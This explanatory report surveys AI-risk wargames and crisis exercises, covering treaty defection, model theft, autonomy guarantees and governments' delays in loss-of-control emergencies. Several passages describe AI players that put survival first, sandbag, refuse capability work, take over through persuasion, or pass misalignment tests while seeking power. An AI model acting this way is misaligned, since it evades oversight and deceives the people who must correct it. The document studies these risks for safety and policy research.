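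The choice of teams also limits which alliances can form. When a game has two countries and one or two companies from each, the obvious alliance is between a government and its own companies. Avin and colleagues saw more variety in the early games, where alliances between governments, or between the heads of rival AI laboratories, could also be stable. Real laboratory heads may know each other better than they know the president, and a game with more laboratories might show whether that matters.

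Cooperation between the two blocs usually depended on governments imposing it on companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think nationalisation combined with an international agreement gives the best chance of success, though such agreements can still collapse. Helpful forms of cooperation included shared findings, joint safety research, common regulation and a pause before the highest level of the technology tree. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, though sometimes it began only halfway through. The facilitators suspect this may reflect the players' own convictions or a cynical bid for soft power. Having such a team did not guarantee a good ending.

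### How a treaty comes apart

The patterns in the 43 games suggest a typical course for a failed agreement:

1. Late in the game, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down development or to carry it out together. The companies support the treaty in public.
2. The parties decide how much effort to put into verification, meaning ways to check that everyone complies.
3. The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply or try to defect. Weak verification makes defection easier.
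4. At least one team with plenty of talent usually defects.
5. The deception comes out and the agreement unravels. Global stability drops sharply, and cyberattacks or military attacks follow.
6. One or more teams hurry to deploy, and the facilitator calls for the safety roll.

In most games, facilitators saw teams cheat in private while posing as honest and denouncing others for unethical behaviour. A company might, for example, sign a treaty that bars it from advancing AI capabilities until all safety research is complete, and then keep advancing them in secret.

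The secret question in the third step is an optional rule that may increase cheating. It prompts every player to consider defecting and makes cheating as easy as complying. A real company that wanted to evade a treaty would have to hide staff, electricity bills and computers, and many people would have a chance to object.

The finding that someone usually defects is compatible with players who mostly keep their word. If a treaty has four parties that decide independently, and each has a 16 per cent chance of defecting, there is an even chance that at least one will. At 30 per cent each, the chance rises to 76 per cent. With two parties at 16 per cent each, the chance that at least one defects is 29 per cent, which may help explain why treaties did better when governments had brought their companies under control.

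Verification would help, but players rarely prioritized audits of the companies building the most advanced AI, even when they complained about deception. The format may explain this, since an audit took one of the two actions a team had for two years of game time, and a real government can do more than two things at once.

Agreements also failed after American elections. The facilitator holds an election every two rounds and decides it by dice, taking account of conditions such as unemployment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, other states could no longer rely on existing agreements. How unreliable they became depended on how players portrayed the new president, and even American players struggled to switch from playing one party's president to the other's. The result may therefore reflect what these players thought of Republicans.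 But any treaty meant to last a decade does face this problem, because a rival has to trust future governments.

### Theft makes restraint harder

Theft of algorithmic secrets or model weights was one of the most common events in all the games. Weights are the numbers a developer obtains by training a model, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. Governments did most of the stealing, but companies did it too. Both usually hacked their rivals, but sometimes used older methods such as bribing employees.

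Players who had neglected security often found out only near the end of the game that a competitor had their technology. By then, one bloc frequently led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so a single successful theft in the last round could erase a lead built over the whole game. A company and its government could combine their cyber power for defence, but the attackers might still succeed on a lucky roll.

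Model theft weakens agreements even among teams that intend to keep them. A company that slows down as promised can still have its model stolen by a team prepared to deploy it at once. Each government must also judge how far behind its rival is, and an undetected theft can make that judgement badly wrong. An agreement on the pace of research would therefore need some protection for existing models.

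### What companies did about safety

The technology companies spent much of their time explaining to governments, including the rival one, why AI safety mattered, but then put most of their own talent into faster progress. Those aiming for radically transformative AI either ignored safety until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it. This is a form of free riding. Published safety research benefits everyone, so each company would prefer a competitor to do the work.

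No team in any of the games delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. Ignorance of the dangers is a poor explanation, since many of the players already knew about them, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so.

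The end of the session is a better explanation. A player who waits in the final round has no later chance to benefit from waiting and may see a rival win. Game theorists have long known that cooperation tends to break down when players know which round is the last. A real executive would not know in advance that this was the final move, and they and their family would have to live with the consequences. The finding still suggests that people who care about AI safety can talk themselves into a gamble when they think a competitor is about to act, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how often they would.

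### The side that is losing attacks first

In quite a few games, a bloc that was behind learned from public research or spying that its rival was close to radically transformative AI, then attacked to prevent the deployment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this pattern "bad losers". For instance, China and Tencent might jointly hack Alphabet to try to halt the project or steal the result. Some attacks were military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons.

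China also used force earlier in some games. In about a third of the most recent ones, it seized Taiwan's leading chip factories, mainly to gain computing power. This set American companies back considerably but did not stop AI development. Military conflict never led to a better ending. It destroyed data centres, caused the loss of researchers and safety work, and gave everyone a reason to deploy AI quickly before the next attack.

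The facilitators noticed that building up military strength could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. Troops and ships are visible, so a rival can respond to or bargain over them. Teams could increase their cyber power in secret, and the other side might learn of it only when the attack came.

These attacks stem from the belief that whoever develops advanced AI first will gain a lasting advantage. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, Predd and colleagues found that the same belief led players to recommend a more aggressive American response, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those players had no Chinese team to provoke them and no victory conditions to meet, so the rules of Intelligence Rising are less likely to be the only cause of the pattern.

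### Promising not to dominate the loser

If a state losing the AI race attacks because it fears domination, a credible promise to leave it alone might prevent the attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that the best outcomes often require guarantees of each state's autonomy. Under such a guarantee, whichever side developed radically transformative AI first would let the other keep its form of government and values. The three facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as committed to Western values, grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if such a guarantee was in place.

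Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state that is behind can stop its rival by attacking, but would lose 60 by doing so. If it waits, it loses 100 if the rival dominates it and 20 if the rival honours a guarantee. When the state thinks the guarantee has an even chance of holding, its expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60, the same as from attacking. It should therefore wait if it thinks the guarantee is more likely than not to hold.

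But the losing state may also fear the AI itself. Suppose an unsafe AI would leave it 200 worse off, whatever the rival had promised. The more likely an unsafe AI seems, the more the state has to trust the rival's guarantee before waiting makes sense.

| Chance that the AI is unsafe | Cost of waiting if the guarantee is certain to hold | Trust in the guarantee needed to prevent an attack |
|---|---|---|
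| 0% | 20 | 50% |
| 10% | 38 | 69% |
| 20% | 56 | 94% |
| 25% | 65 | No guarantee is enough |

With these numbers, a one-in-four chance that the AI is unsafe is enough to make the state attack, even if the guarantee of its autonomy is perfectly reliable, because the guarantee protects it only against the rival, not against an unsafe AI. An autonomy guarantee therefore has to come with evidence of safety that the losing side can check for itself. The games support this to some extent, since opposing states sometimes attacked because the leading companies had neglected safety.

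The guarantee is also hard to make believable, because once China, for example, had developed radically transformative AI, it could go back on its word. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that developers would have to build technical safeguards into the AI, and that the other side would need enough oversight to confirm that they had done so. The state would therefore have to let a rival inspect one of its most sensitive national-security projects, and the facilitators know of no precedent for that degree of cooperation.

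Even honest parties could disagree about what autonomy requires. A Chinese AI system might come with Chinese rules on censorship and surveillance, and Western countries might have to accept those rules if China did not allow them to develop their own systems. China would be in the same position if the United States developed one first. Disputes over territory are even harder, because an agreement that protects every state's autonomy has to settle whether Taiwan counts as a state, which diplomats have failed to do for decades.

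### What changes if the AI is already loose

In Intelligence Rising, teams compete to develop the same technology that endangers them. A team that secretly continues its research might win, so it has a reason to cheat even if everyone else complies. A country has much less to gain by ending cooperation against an AI that has spread through both countries' data centres. If both governments would rather contain it together than fail separately, each mainly needs confidence that the other will do its part. Washington and Beijing face a problem closer to this one in Robot Insurgency.

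In the early games, Avin and colleagues found that players reached agreements more easily when they recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology close to completion or the aftermath of a major accident. Players could then sometimes forgive earlier spying and sabotage. Agreement was also easier when cooperation had begun early and grown over time. The high rate of defection in the later games is therefore probably a poor guide to how often rivals would cheat each other during an AI emergency.

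Governments would still be tempted to cheat. A government might promise to disconnect its infected data centres but secretly keep one running, hoping to capture a copy of the agents and use it later. After years of theft and broken promises, a state might also distrust its rival's warnings and take a request to shut down its own networks as another trick.

The game provides little evidence about the emergency itself, because it tends to end when the AI turns out to be unsafe. In Paris, the moderator narrated the AI's escape and human extinction, and the teams had no chance to respond. Playing two more rounds after a failed safety roll would test more directly whether rivals who had just raced each other could cooperate.

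### Three facilitators' recollections

The findings from the 43 games are based on what three people remember. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not record the games and count how often each event occurred. After each game, facilitators had a form to fill in with a short narrative and a ranking of eleven themes, but they completed it for only 17 games. They also wrote the client a report for about a quarter of the games.

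Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, gave the other three co-authors the forms from their own games. Each of them separately listed answers to three agreed questions, including one about recurring storylines. They then grouped and discussed the answers in a joint session. This procedure reduces the risk that one confident person dictates the result, but phrases such as "quite a few games" are still impressions. They may overstate how often dramatic events such as nuclear war occurred, because these are easier to remember than a treaty that held.

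The same three people helped design the game, ran it, supplied the recollections and wrote the article. They acknowledge that they may have steered the stories in particular directions. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and had compared experiences over the years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. They note that the game focuses on large companies, although smaller ones had produced some of the leading AI systems.

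The players were also a narrow group, tending to be young, educated and affluent. The five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often very concerned about AI risk. Of the 43 groups, 21 played in Britain, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore, and eight entirely online. None of the listed locations is in China, and many players felt more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones. Facilitators report that China behaved responsibly in the games and took AI safety at least as seriously as the United States, but this reflects how mostly Western players with an interest in AI safety imagine a responsible Chinese government.

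People with relevant experience have played through the same rivalry, but the details are classified. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves, including through exercises in which they played the two sides. Sullivan would not reveal how the exercises ended.

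### Tsunami and the period after AGI arrives

Intelligence Rising normally ends around the time someone deploys radically transformative AI. Tsunami, the game RAND described in October 2025, covers AGI's deployment as well as its development. RAND designed it to explore how AGI might change relations between states whose leaders also face economic, military and cultural challenges. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence started the project on its own initiative and drew lessons from the game about how nations might behave and how to design such exercises.

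Both games are based on the premise that competition between states will shape how AGI affects the world. Tsunami focuses on relations between states, whereas much of the deception in Intelligence Rising is between governments and their own companies. An agreement between presidents looks more dependable when a game doesn't test whether companies will comply with it.

Tsunami's longer period matters most for testing autonomy guarantees. The winner of an AI race would have to honour its guarantee for years after deployment, while AGI transformed its economy and armed forces and perhaps made the guarantee seem unnecessary. Intelligence Rising can show whether players will sign such a guarantee and whether it prevents an attack before deployment, but only a game that continues after AGI arrives can test whether the winner honours it.

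## What changes when a player takes the part of the AI?

In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator rolls for safety late in the game and describes the consequences if the AI turns out to be unsafe. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, instead has a player take the part of the AI from the first round. That player has goals the others may not know, and can advise them, bargain with them, stall or lie. The human players therefore face an AI that responds to what they do. RAND's Robot Insurgency groups had no such opponent, because their rogue agents were only described in a briefing.

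### The set-up

In *The Treacherous Turn is finished!*, Kokotajlo (2023) announced an earlier version of this idea, a tabletop role-playing game in which all the players together act as a misaligned AI while a game master controls the humans who oppose it. He recommended it as a way to "red team" AI safety, which means looking for weaknesses by thinking like the adversary. In the later exercise, most players take the roles of human decision-makers, and only one or a few play AIs.

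The exercise takes its story from AI 2027, a scenario the group published in 2025. In the scenario, AI systems speed up the development of better AI and become superhuman by the end of 2027. It has an ending that is disastrous for humanity and a more hopeful one, depending on what governments and other powerful groups decide.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the US president, another played a chief of staff, and one man represented the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, in which AI capabilities advanced at the pace of the scenario. A facilitator from the AI Futures Project guided the session, and the players drew on their own experience in fields such as AI and national security.

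*AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, by Parzival, quotes the organisers' description of a session in Munich, which opens in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human. China has stolen the model's weights and runs its own copy, so research is accelerating in both countries. The organisers chose this date because they considered it the last point at which their scenario was close to a robust prediction. They thought governments were unlikely to intervene in a major way until someone had automated research engineering, but would consider extreme moves after that. The players have to work out what those moves would be.

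Local hosts have varied the format. In Munich, each turn lasted ten minutes and covered one month. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, announced a session whose scenario begins in January 2028, with an AI that can do the work of a remote employee. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the result of an action is truly uncertain. A full session takes three to four hours.

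About 25 exercises informed AI 2027. According to the organisers, most runs end with someone developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The AI follows human intentions in some runs and is misaligned in others. Cyberattacks happen every time, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs have escalated to a third world war. The organisers' description doesn't give counts for these outcomes, so it doesn't show how often humans lose.

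The 25 early runs also can't independently support the scenario, because the group used them to write AI 2027. The group then based further runs on it. If a later run resembles the scenario, that may only be because the players had read it, which the hosts in both Munich and Montréal recommended.

### What the dice decide

Adler, playing the AI, first rolled dice to determine its values. The result was bad for the humans because the AI, though not evil, would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose. An AI like that has good reason to be helpful as long as nobody threatens to replace it or switch it off, so the other players may see nothing wrong until they try.

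The AI's possible goals include aligned ones, misaligned ones and mixtures. In one run, part of the AI's goal was to follow its developer's specification, which sets out how a model should behave. The players used OpenAI's real specification. The AI player's first priority was principles such as human rights, and its second was obeying the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it became important who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt, because an obedient AI can still be dangerous if the wrong person gives the orders.

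The dice settle the AI's goals at the start, rather than near the end as in Intelligence Rising. Players therefore have to decide over several rounds how far to trust a system whose goals they can only infer from its behaviour. This makes the exercise more informative about the period before a loss of control, including whether anyone notices.

### Two games at The Curve

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (2024) describes an early version that two groups played in November 2024 at The Curve, an AI conference. Its story began in 2026. Mowshowitz played OpenAI, imitating its chief executive Sam Altman, until he lost a power struggle over a merged American AI project because of a die roll. He then played Elon Musk. The researcher Jan Kulveit played the AIs.

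Mowshowitz attributes the game's good ending to a dice roll that gave Kulveit's AIs goals very close to true morality. He thinks the same decisions would have ended badly with misaligned AIs, which he considers far more likely in such a scenario. The players agreed on a pause near the end, but he judged it too loose to work and expected that misaligned AIs would have prevented a stricter one.

The player in the role of Altman gave little attention to alignment during the game because he didn't think Altman would have given it much. At one point the company's players took their concerns to the president, who was busy with geopolitics and did not respond.

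He was most surprised by how strongly players were drawn to trusting the AIs. An AI only had to seem helpful and aligned, without manipulating anyone, because each leader expected rivals to hand over decisions to their own AIs and feared losing by not doing the same. Only a collective agreement could have stopped this, and it would be hard to police because inspectors, who can count chips in a data centre, would struggle to establish whether a president had asked an AI what to do.

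### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

One participant later played two versions of the exercise that differed in which government took the danger seriously. In one, modelled on the Plan A scenario, the US government was more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect it to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

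In the other game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It regarded both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The American government, the AI companies, Europe and the safety community behaved roughly as their players expected the real ones to, and the AIs won easily.

China's proposals failed because the United States had far more computing power and more international influence. Even if China put safety first at home and spent everything it had on catching up, it would have nothing to offer an American government that expected to win and wasn't afraid of its own AI. In Plan A, by contrast, China would probably lose the race without a deal, so it had reason to accept almost any share the United States offered. When China made a counterproposal in that game, even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because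 they feared opposing Washington.

The AI in the Optimal China game sought power within certain ethical limits. American companies tested their models for misalignment, but this AI passed because the tests looked mainly for outrageous actions, which it would not have taken. Tests for quiet power-seeking are also hard to build in reality, because the tester has to create a convincing situation in which a model could gain power.

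During the same game, someone destroyed data centres with non-nuclear missiles. This removed much of the world's computing power and made Taiwan's chip factories more important. For example, if the world had 100 units of computing power and Taiwan added three a month, a month's production would equal 3 per cent of the total. After strikes that left 30 units, it would equal 10 per cent. An attack intended to slow the race could therefore give both powers a stronger motive to fight over Taiwan.

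Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have been bolder, especially by pressing for a deal early. He agreed that its position was difficult and wanted to play the scenario again to see whether China could win. The game starts only about nine months before superintelligence, which leaves China few turns to narrow the gap or change minds in Washington.

One game of each kind is not enough to show that a pause succeeds if Washington leads it and fails if Beijing does. Dice determine the AI player's goals, and a well-behaved AI may have made Plan A easier. A different American player might also have listened to China. The bargaining logic is more persuasive than the two results because readers can check it without replaying the games.

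### What share would a leader accept?

A small model shows why the same pause is much easier for one government to arrange than for the other. Suppose the deal gives a side a share *s* of the benefits of advanced AI. A side that loses the race gets nothing, and a catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing. The side should accept the deal if:

*s* × (1 − risk under the deal) > chance of winning × (1 − risk in a race)

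In this example, whose numbers are all invented, the deal carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and the United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning a race. If Washington thinks the risk of catastrophe in a race is 10 per cent, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to it, so it will demand at least 0.81 ÷ 0.98, or 83 per cent, of the benefits of the deal. If it thinks the risk is 60 per cent, racing is worth only 0.36 and it will accept 37 per cent.

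| Washington's estimate of the risk in a race | Share it demands with a 90% chance of winning | Share it demands with a 60% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 61% |
| 10% | 83% | 55% |
| 30% | 64% | 43% |
| 60% | 37% | 24% |

In the first case, China has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Even if it thinks a race carries only a 10 per cent risk, it would do better to accept any share above about 9 per cent than to race. This fits Plan A, where the leading power wanted a deal and the weaker one had little reason to refuse.

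In the model, a deal is possible even with a fairly complacent American government, as long as China can accept a small share. When Washington demands 83 per cent, the remaining 17 per cent is more than China needs. In Optimal China, China could not accept a small share because it considered American dominance unacceptable. If China insists on 30 per cent, Washington has to settle for 70, and with these numbers it will do so only if it puts the risk in a race at about 24 per cent or more.

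China can try to raise that estimate with evidence about the danger, or it can try to catch up. If the American chance of winning falls from 90 to 60 per cent, Washington's demand at a 10 per cent risk drops from 83 to 55 per cent. But catching up takes longer than nine months, and a closer race might be more dangerous. An early offer, which Kokotajlo favoured, would help most if American leaders were still unsure they would win.

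Distrust can eliminate a deal that both sides would otherwise accept. Suppose there is an even chance that the agreement collapses and the race resumes, after China has used the pause to reduce the American chance of winning to 60 per cent. If Washington puts the risk from AI in a race at 10 per cent, it will refuse to sign even if offered all the benefits. If it puts the risk at 60 per cent, it will still sign, but it will ask for 49 per cent of the benefits instead of 37. A government that is seriously afraid of the AI can therefore tolerate much more cheating by its rival than one that is only mildly worried.

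The model leaves out the AI player, who also has a stake in the talks. If the AI benefits from a race, it can tell Washington the risk is 10 per cent rather than 60.

### Advisers who shape the decision

Persuasion matters a great deal in these games. Once AI is capable enough, every important leader needs AI advisers to keep up with the others, so the AI player can speak to all of them. In the Optimal China game, the participant who had played both versions concluded that AIs could take over the world through persuasion quite early, when they were very good at it but not yet superhuman.

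Persuasion could also make an obedient AI dangerous. An AI with bad values may do little damage as long as it follows its specification and accepts correction. But if it gradually convinces the people in charge that the specification needs changes, they may approve revisions that bring it closer to what the AI wanted all along, without the AI ever breaking a rule.

Whether real systems will be this persuasive is uncertain, and the same participant had doubts about it. At The Curve, Mowshowitz met people who believed that the best human persuaders are already close to the limit. He found this absurd, since an AI could imitate those persuaders and also have unlimited time to think, detailed knowledge and no emotional lapses, but he said his arguments had convinced nobody. He also noticed that the timing of superhuman persuasion strongly affected how the game developed.

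That point is an assumption that no player can demonstrate at the table, because a person playing the AI has only ordinary human charm. If the AI is supposed to be irresistible, the facilitator has to rule that a leader gives in, and the takeover then depends on that ruling. The delegation Mowshowitz described is better evidence, because players chose it without such a ruling.

AI players also exploit conflicts between humans. A dispute between two companies, or between a company and its government, gives each side a reason to want the AI's help, which the AI can use to bargain. In one run, the Trump administration took over the leading American company. The AI had fairly good values but did not trust the administration, and its player refused to do any more work on capabilities until people the AI trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. The player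 who reported this run considered it unrealistic because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of values.

How good the AI's values were would hardly have mattered to the government at that moment. An AI that decides who may run a company has escaped its government's control, even if it picks better people. The Americans also had little time to find out whether it was bluffing, because China was still racing.

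### AIs that refuse to build their successors

In another run, every AI was misaligned, and the AI players surprised the other participants by declining to build superintelligences because they did not believe their characters could control them. A misaligned AI trying to survive or achieve its goals has the same problem controlling a more powerful successor as its developers have controlling it.

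If real AIs reasoned this way, humans might gain time. But AIs would face the same competition that companies do, and one that held back would have to consider that another company's AI might go ahead. If a system refuses to work, its developer also has reason to replace it with one that believes, rightly or wrongly, that its methods for aligning a successor are good enough.

One reply is that people race partly because they are unsure how great the danger is. Smarter AIs would understand the danger better and might coordinate more easily, while human abilities stay the same. But the refusal makes sense only while the AI cannot solve alignment. If a system slightly smarter than people can solve it, that system can build a successor that shares its goals, and the humans lose the time they had gained.

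### How many AIs should a game contain?

Some critics think the exercise includes too few AIs. After the Optimal China game, one reader argued that an AI's goals will come mostly from its system prompt and the software around it, while its specification will act as a set of limits. On this view, a million copies of one model with different instructions would be a million equally intelligent AIs with different goals. A game with one to four AI factions would leave out most of them, and the reader wanted to see a more decentralised run.

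An organiser replied that computing power is distributed very unevenly. In that game, the AIs in OpenAI's own data centres all had essentially the same instructions and worked towards the company's goals. They made up 20 per cent of all AIs at the start and at one point slightly more than half. The five largest factions controlled about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. Thousands of minor AIs could cause trouble or give warnings, but one to four factions reasonably approximated those that held power.

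The participant added that the game was meant to represent the rest too. For part of the game, the leading model was available only inside its company. Later, the public also had access to frontier AIs. These did not change the outcome, though they might have if governments had agreed on a pause.

The organiser's answer works well for a contest of strength, in which small factions hardly count, but less well for a pause, because one laboratory that nobody was watching can make a treaty fail. Minor AIs could also matter as witnesses. If a dominant AI were deceiving its developer, one of the many small systems outside the company might notice and say so. A game that combines them all into a single background role makes this less likely.

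AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* addresses the same issue in a written scenario that opens with a four-way race in early 2027. A writer can give each AI separate goals and follow all of them, which a facilitator with a dozen people and half an hour per round can't do for long.

### Aligned AIs on opposite sides

None of the accounts from these games describes two governments using aligned AIs together against a rogue one, although an aligned AI might be a government's best defence and two governments might defend themselves better together. AIs with different system prompts often came into conflict in the Optimal China game, and the AI that refused to work for its company's new management was still prepared to sabotage China. An AI loyal to one government's aims may well continue that government's rivalry.

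In the standard opening, China runs a stolen copy of the American model, so both governments may depend on systems with the same underlying values. If those values are good, the two copies might trust each other more easily than their governments do. But copies with bad values could cooperate against both governments while each tells its own that the other side is the threat. Different instructions could still bring the copies into conflict, and the players would have to guess which of these was happening.

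One run shows how hard it is for the other players to guess whether the AI is aligned. They did not know that the Western AI was aligned. Whenever they tried to get it to show its full abilities, the AI player declared that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The other Western players were horrified and took this as proof of misalignment. After the game, the AI player explained that the aim had been a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

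 The open announcement makes the misunderstanding more striking, since an AI with something to hide would have had reason to underperform quietly.

An aligned AI may refuse to work because it thinks its developers are moving too fast, and a misaligned one may refuse because it fears its successor, so refusal is a poor clue to whether an AI is aligned. Passing a test may not be strong evidence either. For example, if half of all AIs were misaligned, and a test for outrageous behaviour flagged one in ten of those and no aligned ones, an AI that passed would still have a 47 per cent chance of being misaligned.

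This makes the attribution problem in Robot Insurgency harder. A government with an AI adviser would also have to decide whether to believe it about who attacked, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe Washington's. Organisers could study this easily by asking every human player, before each round, to write down the chance that each AI is aligned, and comparing the answers with the dice rolls afterwards.

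### The same exercise without an AI role

An adapted version gives some idea of how much the AI player matters. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, ran a game for 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw in September 2025. They played four rounds in three hours, starting from January 2029. The published list of roles includes governments, AI companies, farming businesses, campaigners, funders and the media, but no AI.

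American companies reached AGI after the second round. The United States tightened controls on chip exports, a brief agreement to pause AI collapsed, and China began to stockpile food. By the last turn the world was close to war. Sentient Futures had earlier run the AI Futures exercise twice, once unchanged and once in an animal-welfare version, and reports that every run ended in escalation between the United States and China. Rivalry between governments can apparently lead to a bad outcome even without a scheming AI, although the runs shared organisers and much of their design.

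A strike in the Warsaw game also bears on defection. Vegan employees at a large AI company stopped work over the use of its technology in farming, and the strike briefly succeeded. Once the company had AGI, it no longer needed them, and the US government ordered their dismissal. A company that wants to evade a treaty today needs many employees to keep the secret, but it would need far fewer if AI did its research.

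### Objections and the organisers' answers

A person cannot play a superintelligence, as Adler admitted. He expected all his plans to be worse than a real one's, and the AI in the story should soon have become smarter than he was. This limitation probably makes the AI too weak in some runs. The AI can also end up too strong if a facilitator compensates by letting vague plans succeed.

Kokotajlo's case for The Treacherous Turn partly answers this objection. People can find weaknesses by taking the adversary's side, even if a real adversary would find more. The objection is also weaker for the early rounds, when the AI is only somewhat better than people at some tasks. In a discussion of *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, one commenter suggested letting an online crowd play the AI, since many people working together could plan much faster than the other players. The crowd would still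 be human, but it would give the AI side a real advantage instead of one invented for the game.

The organisers also choose the timeline, which left Beijing with about nine months in the Optimal China game. They are open about their assumptions. They called 2027 their single most likely year when they published AI 2027, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They say they were not trying to reach any particular ending when they wrote it, and added the hopeful branch after finishing the first. The organiser who defended the number of factions also invited the critic to join a game and write a different scenario. Someone who expects slower progress could therefore start the game earlier and see whether China does better, though each starting date would need many runs to average out the luck of the dice.

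Adjudication is a weakness here as well. One player in the AI Futures exercise wanted accurate responses to creative strategies but felt that the game master had time only for quick, improvised rulings. The same player had also tried The Endgame, which *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes as a three-round role-play for about 40 people. It took an hour and a half, compared with more than six hours for the AI Futures game, and the player thought they had learned about as much from it.

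Outsiders have little evidence to settle such complaints. The participant who compared the two governments withheld their own role and the other players' names under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not identify who said it. Confidentiality may help officials and company staff play candidly, but it also prevents readers from knowing whether the person who rejected China's offer had ever worked in government. Mowshowitz reported secondhand that the one group with more national-security experience had a rather hopeful game.

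The organisers defend the exercise mainly as a way to learn. According to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, reviews have been positive and people have found it useful for working out their views on how AI will develop. The team hopes to reach millions of players with an online version in which language models could play the other characters. One reader who offered to help build it complained that the published summary had very little information about the mechanics. The rules of an online game would have to be written in code, and the game could record every roll and move.

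## Why do governments act late in these exercises?

Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France who took part in simulated AI crises spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes what held them back. The officials had no agreed definition of an AI emergency and no trustworthy way to assess the AI model themselves. They depended on its developer for information, and in the scenario their own government had funded that developer. International negotiations moved too slowly to help.

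This evidence doesn't measure delay in hours. The second turn of a "Day After" exercise is much the same however quickly a group decides, so the sessions can show what players get stuck on but not how much damage their hesitation would do.

### FlowGPT and its open-weight rival

RAND Europe developed the three exercises with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They based the material on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a Cabinet.

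The crisis centres on FlowGPT, a fictional model among the most capable in the world. The state has publicly backed its developer. Criminals are using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the ministers have to decide what to do. At this stage they can put pressure on the developer, for instance to restrict access. In the second turn a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints. Anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

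This scenario involves criminal misuse rather than rogue AI, because FlowGPT does what its users ask and the police could in principle stop an attack by arresting someone. The lessons about thresholds, testing and disclosure still apply, since a government facing a rogue AI would also need to recognise an emergency and get information from a company. The second turn comes closest to a loss of control, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, just as it couldn't recall one that had copied itself onto other people's servers.

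The remedies carry over less well to a rogue AI. Restricting access to FlowGPT would stop some criminals but not an AI that already runs elsewhere. Sharing intelligence with a potential adversary might help its hackers, but that adversary could be a necessary partner if the rogue AI were in its own networks.

### Five scenarios in 26 games

RAND's synthesis on loss of control covers a wider range of crises, drawing on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026 using five scenarios. Two concern energy, one in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula. The rest are Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. In every scenario AGI has advanced faster than governance, and players have to propose immediate and longer-term responses. RAND's analysts then looked for the issues, capabilities and playbooks (prepared plans) that players thought they would need if public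 trust, the economy and technical control were all at risk.

Not all 26 were rogue-AI emergencies. Business and Civil Society deals with economic disruption, and in Cyber Surprise an escaped AI is only one possible culprit. The range is still useful, because a government that can't evaluate an AI system will have trouble in an energy crisis as well as a cyberattack.

The method also tends to produce reports that explain failure by a lack of preparation. If a facilitator asks a group which capabilities and playbooks it lacks, the group will name some. Players are less likely to report that they had enough information but lacked the nerve to act on it.

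### No agreed point at which an emergency begins

Companies and public bodies suffer cyberattacks all the time, so the European officials had to decide when the pace and scale of the attacks made them a national crisis rather than a routine operational problem. They wanted governments to agree on such thresholds beforehand. In the cyber-crisis games in the report that The Republic of Agora republished, every debate similarly centered on whether the country was at war.

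*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks also lacked a consistent approach to escalation, and that there was no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. This was a policy study rather than an exercise, so it supports the officials' complaint independently.

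A threshold based on the obvious measure, the amount of harm so far, would work badly for a rogue AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) places scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people are affected and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the course of the harm. An AI agent that had copied itself onto 2,000 servers in nine countries without yet damaging anything would have a severity close to zero but a high persistence. A government whose threshold was based on deaths or financial losses would not act yet, even though the agent might be getting harder to stop every hour.

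*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests proposed criteria on ten incidents. For each one, the researchers varied details such as the number of countries affected and whether the developer's data was available, to find when the classification would change. Access to this data matters a great deal for delay, because if a classification depends on data that only the developer holds, a government may be unable to tell whether an incident has crossed even a well-drafted threshold.

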